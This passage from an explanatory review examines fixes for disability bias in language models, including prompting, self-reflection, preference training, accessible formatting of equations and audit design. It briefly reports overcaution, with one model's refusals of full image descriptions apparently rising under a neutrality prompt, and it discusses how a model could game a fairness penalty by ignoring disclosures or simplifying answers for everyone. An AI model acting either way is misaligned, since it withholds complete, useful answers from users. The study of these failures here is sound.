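| Disability mentioned in the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 (of 10) | Ranked first with the instructions (of 10) |
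|---|---|---|
| "Disability", unspecified | 5 | 10 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| All | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

Only the improvements for deafness and unspecified disability were statistically significant on their own. The instructions made no difference for depression, and the CV that mentioned autism still lost seven out of ten comparisons.

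The custom version also kept some of the old reasoning, such as the suggestion that a focus on disability justice might mean less experience in other areas. It used the word "commendable" 23 times, usually just before a criticism, about the CVs that mentioned a disability, and never about the other CV.

The experiment can't show whether the instructions made GPT-4 fairer or just made it favour any mention of disability, because the CV with the disability items was the better one in every trial. Researchers would also need to pair a disabled candidate with a better qualified candidate who mentions no disability, and check that GPT-4 still prefers the better qualified one. Glazko and colleagues write that they would be "dismayed" if readers concluded that their instructions had solved the problem.

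### Asking a model to check its own answer

A model can also check its own answer for stereotypes. Iyer, Jha and Pradhan (2025), in *Examining and Mitigating Ability-bias in LLMs via Self-Reflection*, tried this with GPT-3.5 on questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Each question presents a disabled person and a non-disabled person and asks which of them fits a description. Half of the questions don't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "cannot be determined". The other half supply the missing fact.

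After each answer, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain its reasoning, identify any biases or stereotypes, and rewrite the answer. On the 140 questions without enough information, correct answers rose from 89 to 128, and answers containing stereotypes fell from 63 to 1.

The rewriting made eleven answers worse, and the model sometimes added facts that weren't in the question. Some of the improvement might have come from giving the model a second attempt, regardless of the instructions.

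The right answer to the ambiguous questions is always to draw no conclusion, so a model that refused to infer anything from a disability would get them all right. But that model would tell a wheelchair user who feels unwell to take a walk. Newer models have trouble balancing caution with use of the disclosure too. GPT-5.6-Luna had this problem when Zhang and colleagues made it first decide whether group membership mattered.

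### Neutral wording and lists of equipment

The broadest test of a prompt comes from a study of image descriptions, *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026). The study gave 15 models 200 realistic synthetic images of people. Each model was asked to describe the person, first with no mention of disability and then "considering they may have" one of nine kinds of disability. A judge model compared the two descriptions and flagged any claims in the second that went beyond the first.

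In the paper's illustration, a person working at a desk in a calm, tidy office is described as "withdrawn and tense" once the prompt mentions mental health. One small model suggested that a woman sweeping a floor might have obsessive-compulsive disorder.

The researchers then added a sentence asking for a factual and neutral description without assumptions, stereotypes or character judgements. The share of descriptions with unsupported claims fell in all 15 models, including from 39% to 4% in Claude Haiku 4.5, from 37% to 1% in Grok 4 and from 94% to 32% in Gemma 3 4B. A separate score for the attitude expressed towards the person improved much less. In Claude Haiku 4.5, 84% of descriptions still scored worse than the neutral ones, down from 91%.

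The paper also reports that GPT-4o mini refused to give a full description in 41% of cases, up from 22%. That would be a serious side effect, but the figure may be a mistake. GPT-4o mini's results with the extra sentence match GPT-4o's exactly on five of the six measures and almost exactly on the sixth, which suggests someone mixed up the data.

This prompt suits the task because nothing in the images shows a disability, so the best description is the one the model would have given anyway. But it could do harm in a conversation where the disability matters, because "avoid assumptions" might discourage a model from assuming that a deaf traveller can't hear station announcements.

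Another approach is to give the model more information about disability. In an appendix to *AccessEval*, Panda and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B by adding a list of assistive technologies to the prompt, such as screen readers for blind people, captions for deaf people and speech-generating devices for people with speech impairments.

The list helped most with speech impairments, where the answers had been worst. Across the two models and six subjects, the average score for questions about speech impairments rose in 9 of 12 cases. The largest gain was for Ministral 8B on technology, from 7.05 to 7.69 out of 10. Scores for hearing rose in five cases and fell in five. Scores for vision rose in one case and fell in eight, though most of the changes were tiny. (These counts come from the paper's table. Its text gives slightly different ones for speech and hearing.) Perhaps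 the models already had enough information about blindness, and the list only led them to mention equipment that nobody had asked about.

A direct instruction can also reduce a specific fault in newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 encouraged masking less often, by a clear margin, only when the prompt told them not to recommend it. But whoever writes the prompt has to know about the fault first.

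Wang and colleagues gave three of the larger models in their study four different general instructions to be unbiased. These mostly made the models worse at recognising when groups should be treated differently. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to single out groups where it wasn't appropriate. The researchers doubt that any single prompt can tell a model when a difference matters.

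### Why identical answers are the wrong target

Training can change a model's behaviour without an added sentence in every prompt. In the image study, the researchers also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They generated two captions for each of 1,045 single-person photographs, one from a prompt that mentioned a disability and one from a prompt that didn't. Whenever the judge flagged the caption from the disability prompt, they marked the other as preferred.

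Panda and colleagues report that training two small models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on comparisons between captions reduced unsupported claims more than the prompt did and removed the stereotypes entirely. But every comparison favored the caption written without the disability. A model could learn from this to ignore disability altogether, and that wouldn't have lowered its test scores.

The same thing can happen in a chatbot if its developer penalises every difference between answers with and without a disclosure. Suppose a reward model gives slightly higher scores to simplified physics answers for wheelchair users. To remove this stereotype, the developer subtracts five points from any answer that differs from the one given without a disclosure. The scores are invented.

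| Who asks, and the answer | Original score | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user, standard physics answer | 7 | 7 |
| Wheelchair user, simplified physics answer | 8 | 3 |
| Screen reader user, standard equations | 4 | 4 |
| Screen reader user, equations written out in words | 8 | 3 |

The penalty removes the stereotype, but it also makes the model give the screen reader user equations that the software may read badly. A smaller penalty of two points would remove the stereotype and keep the accommodation, but only because the accommodation happens to have the larger advantage in this example. The model could also avoid the penalty by simplifying physics for everybody.

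Removing part of a model's internal activity, as Yan and colleagues did, has the same weakness. If researchers removed the activity that changes when a user says "I use a screen reader", the disclosure would no longer lead the model to write out the equations.

Identical treatment is still the right target when a disability can't be relevant. In *Who's Asking?*, Panda and colleagues studied models' guesses about users' income and education. They recommend counterfactual fine-tuning (further training on prompts that differ in a single detail) and teaching models to decline to guess. Declining seems achievable even for small models, since Phi 4 Mini guessed only 15% of the time on neutral questions and 13% on questions that mentioned a disability. Qwen 2.5 72B guessed 94% and 97% of the time, respectively.

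### Keeping the content and changing the format

A better training target would keep the content and standard of the answer the same when a user discloses a disability or diagnosis, but let the format and any relevant facts change. Upadhyay and colleagues argue for separating format from content in this way, and want disabled experts in each subject to help evaluate the results.

The screen reader user who asked for the Black–Scholes derivation got a comparison with insurance instead. The table shows three steps from the standard answer and how a model could have written them for someone listening. V is the option price, S is the stock price, t is time, r is the interest rate and σ (sigma) measures how much the stock price varies.

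| Step | Standard answer | Rewritten for listening |
|---|---|---|
| Apply Itô's lemma, the rule for randomly moving prices | dV = (∂V/∂t) dt + (∂V/∂S) dS + ½ (∂²V/∂S²) (dS)² | "The change in V equals the sum of three terms. Term one: the partial derivative of V with respect to t, times d t. Term two: the partial derivative of V with respect to S, times d S. Term three: one half times the second partial derivative of V with respect to S, times the square of d S." |
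| Set up a portfolio without risk | Π = V − ΔS, where Δ = ∂V/∂S | "Hold one option and sell delta shares. Delta is the partial derivative of V with respect to S. The portfolio is worth V minus the product of delta and S." |
| State the result | ∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² (∂²V/∂S²) + rS (∂V/∂S) − rV = 0 | "Four terms add up to zero. Term one: the partial derivative of V with respect to t. Term two: one half times sigma squared times S squared times the second partial derivative of V with respect to S. Term three: r times S times the partial derivative of V with respect to S. Term four: minus r times V." |

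The rewritten version is longer, but it has the same steps and requires the same knowledge of calculus. Announcing the number of terms tells the listener how much is coming, and numbering them makes it easier to go back to a particular term. The model could end by offering the equations in MathML, a markup language for mathematics that many screen readers can handle, instead of offering to adjust the level as the original answer did.

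Developers would need some training examples that favor answers adapted to the disclosure and others that favor answers unchanged by it. When a wheelchair user asks about physics, the standard answer should be preferred. When a screen reader user asks for a derivation, the written-out version should be preferred to both the insurance comparison and the raw markup. When someone who can't stand asks what to do about feeling unwell, a suggestion they can follow while seated should be preferred to a suggestion to take a walk.

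The scoring would also have to change, because Upadhyay's index counts equations written out in words as lost notation. Training a model to do well on that index would teach it to give blind users raw markup. It would be safer to list the steps and facts a complete answer needs and have a grader check for each one in whatever form it appears.

Advice can't be checked against a list of steps, so it needs a different kind of training example. Wohn and colleagues propose teaching models to distinguish what a user seems to want from what a disclosure merely suggests. The training data could flag recommendations that depend mainly on the word "autistic". If a tired autistic worker says they want to make friends at work, that wish should influence the answer more than the diagnosis does.

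No experiment seems to have trained a model this way for disability by early December 2026.

### What users could control

To get better advice, one autistic adult interviewed by Wohn and colleagues suggested describing relevant traits, such as being very logical and struggling in social situations, without mentioning autism. The team's audit slightly supports this, since "introverted" changed most models' advice about drinks less than "autistic" did. But "introverted" still made the advice more cautious, so mentioning a trait can also lead to stereotyping.

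A model could also ask one question before it answers. It might ask the tired worker, "Would somewhere quieter help, or do you just need an early night?" A question is worth asking if the reply would change the advice, so the model shouldn't ask one when a wheelchair user wants a physics derivation. Several questions in a row can be a barrier, as they were for the autistic Reddit user whose mind went blank when ChatGPT kept asking them.

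Another participant advised asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. A single comparison is weak evidence because a model's answers can vary even when the disclosure has no effect. Suppose a model recommends staying home 40% of the time, with or without the disclosure. The two answers will still disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), and the user could easily blame the disclosure. The question without the disclosure also has to be asked in a chat that can't draw on the assistant's memory.

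Wohn and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could show how often it would give each recommendation, as the charts in their interviews did, along with its reasons. This may make sense only for important decisions, because generating many answers to one question costs more and takes longer.

The researchers also propose a slider that users could move between comforting advice and encouragement to take a chance. It could work through activation steering, a technique that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes. Most chatbots offer only a button to generate another answer, which doesn't let users say what should change. But someone asking for help may not know which kind of advice they need, and a slider set to "bold" could remove important warnings, such as the risk of night shifts for someone with bipolar disorder.

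Several participants wanted to enter their traits themselves in a form or menu, instead of having the system learn them automatically. One liked temporary chats, where they could mention autism without affecting later answers, and imagined switching between an autistic and a neurotypical mode.

To organise these ideas, Wohn and colleagues use five principles of consent that Im and colleagues (2021) developed for social platforms.

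| Principle | What it would mean for a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | The chatbot uses only what the user has chosen to share |
| Informed | The user knows how the company stores the information and how it may affect answers |
| Revertible | The user can remove a message or chat from the chatbot's memory without deleting the conversation |
| Specific | The user can share particular traits and needs, and not just a label |
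| Unburdensome | None of this takes much effort |

The "informed" principle is especially hard to meet with current systems, because nobody can predict how a disclosure will change a particular answer. Developers could at least publish audit results. The "voluntary" principle may already be hard to meet too. One person Taheri and colleagues interviewed thought ChatGPT had inferred their blindness from the transcripts they edited, although Wohn and colleagues knew of no way for a model to identify someone as autistic unless the person says so.

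The last two principles conflict, since being specific takes effort. A written profile gives users precise control over what the chatbot uses, but they have to write it and keep it up to date. Automatic memory spares them that work but gives them less control.

### Who has to do the work?

All these controls can give disabled users work that other users don't have. Upadhyay and colleagues raise this objection to the advice that users should "just ask for full detail", which they call a coping mechanism rather than a solution. Each additional request takes more effort to type with an eye-tracker than with a keyboard.

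The objection is convincing when the standard behaviour is wrong. A blind user shouldn't need a setting to include equations, because anyone who asks for a derivation wants them. Controls also can't fix a problem the user doesn't notice, such as a missing paragraph, and they don't help a pupil or job applicant whom someone else describes to a chatbot.

The objection is weaker when only the user knows the answer. A model can't learn from training whether a particular autistic person enjoys loud bars. Some of the people Wohn and colleagues interviewed wanted cautious advice and others hated it, so any fixed level of caution would be wrong for somebody. Asking people what they want is then part of treating them as individuals, provided they don't have to repeat their answers. Most of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed liked memory because it saved them from repeating themselves.

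Developers should therefore fix what they can without knowing more about the person, and give users control over the rest. A user who never opens the settings should still get complete answers and fair consideration. At the time of their study, Wohn and colleagues knew of no chatbot that explicitly dealt with the trade-off between safety and opportunity. The systems they knew of kept whatever level of caution resulted from training.

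### Testing whether a fix works

An audit after a fix has to measure stereotyping, accommodation and accuracy together, because a bad fix can score well on one or two of them. These three hypothetical models illustrate the problem.

| What the model does after the fix | Avoids stereotypes? | Makes accommodations? | Gives accurate, complete answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every disclosure | Yes | No | Yes, by the usual standard |
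| Adapts every answer to the disability | No | Often | Not always |
| Declines to answer when a disability comes up | Mostly | No | No |

To catch all three, an audit would need questions where the disability should change the substance of the answer, only its format, or nothing at all. For each question, graders could check the answer against a list of required facts, then look separately for unsupported claims about the person. Disabled people should judge whether the accommodations are useful.

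The audit should use the same questions before and after the fix, including some with no disclosure. Otherwise a developer could close the gap by making everyone's answers worse. It should also use disclosures that didn't appear in the training examples or the instructions, since a model might learn to handle "I am autistic" well and still stereotype someone who mentions a support worker.

An average over many disabilities can hide a failure on one of them. In the CV experiment, the instructions raised the overall share of first places from 25% to 62%, but nothing improved for depression.

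Reporting each disability separately requires more data. Ten trials per CV were enough to detect the jump from 1 to 9 for deafness, but not to tell whether the rise from 5 to 8 for blindness was real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 50% to 80%, a study would need about 40 trials with the instructions and 40 without. Those trials should also use many different CVs, because ranking one student's CV 40 times provides little evidence of how the instructions would work for a nurse or an accountant.
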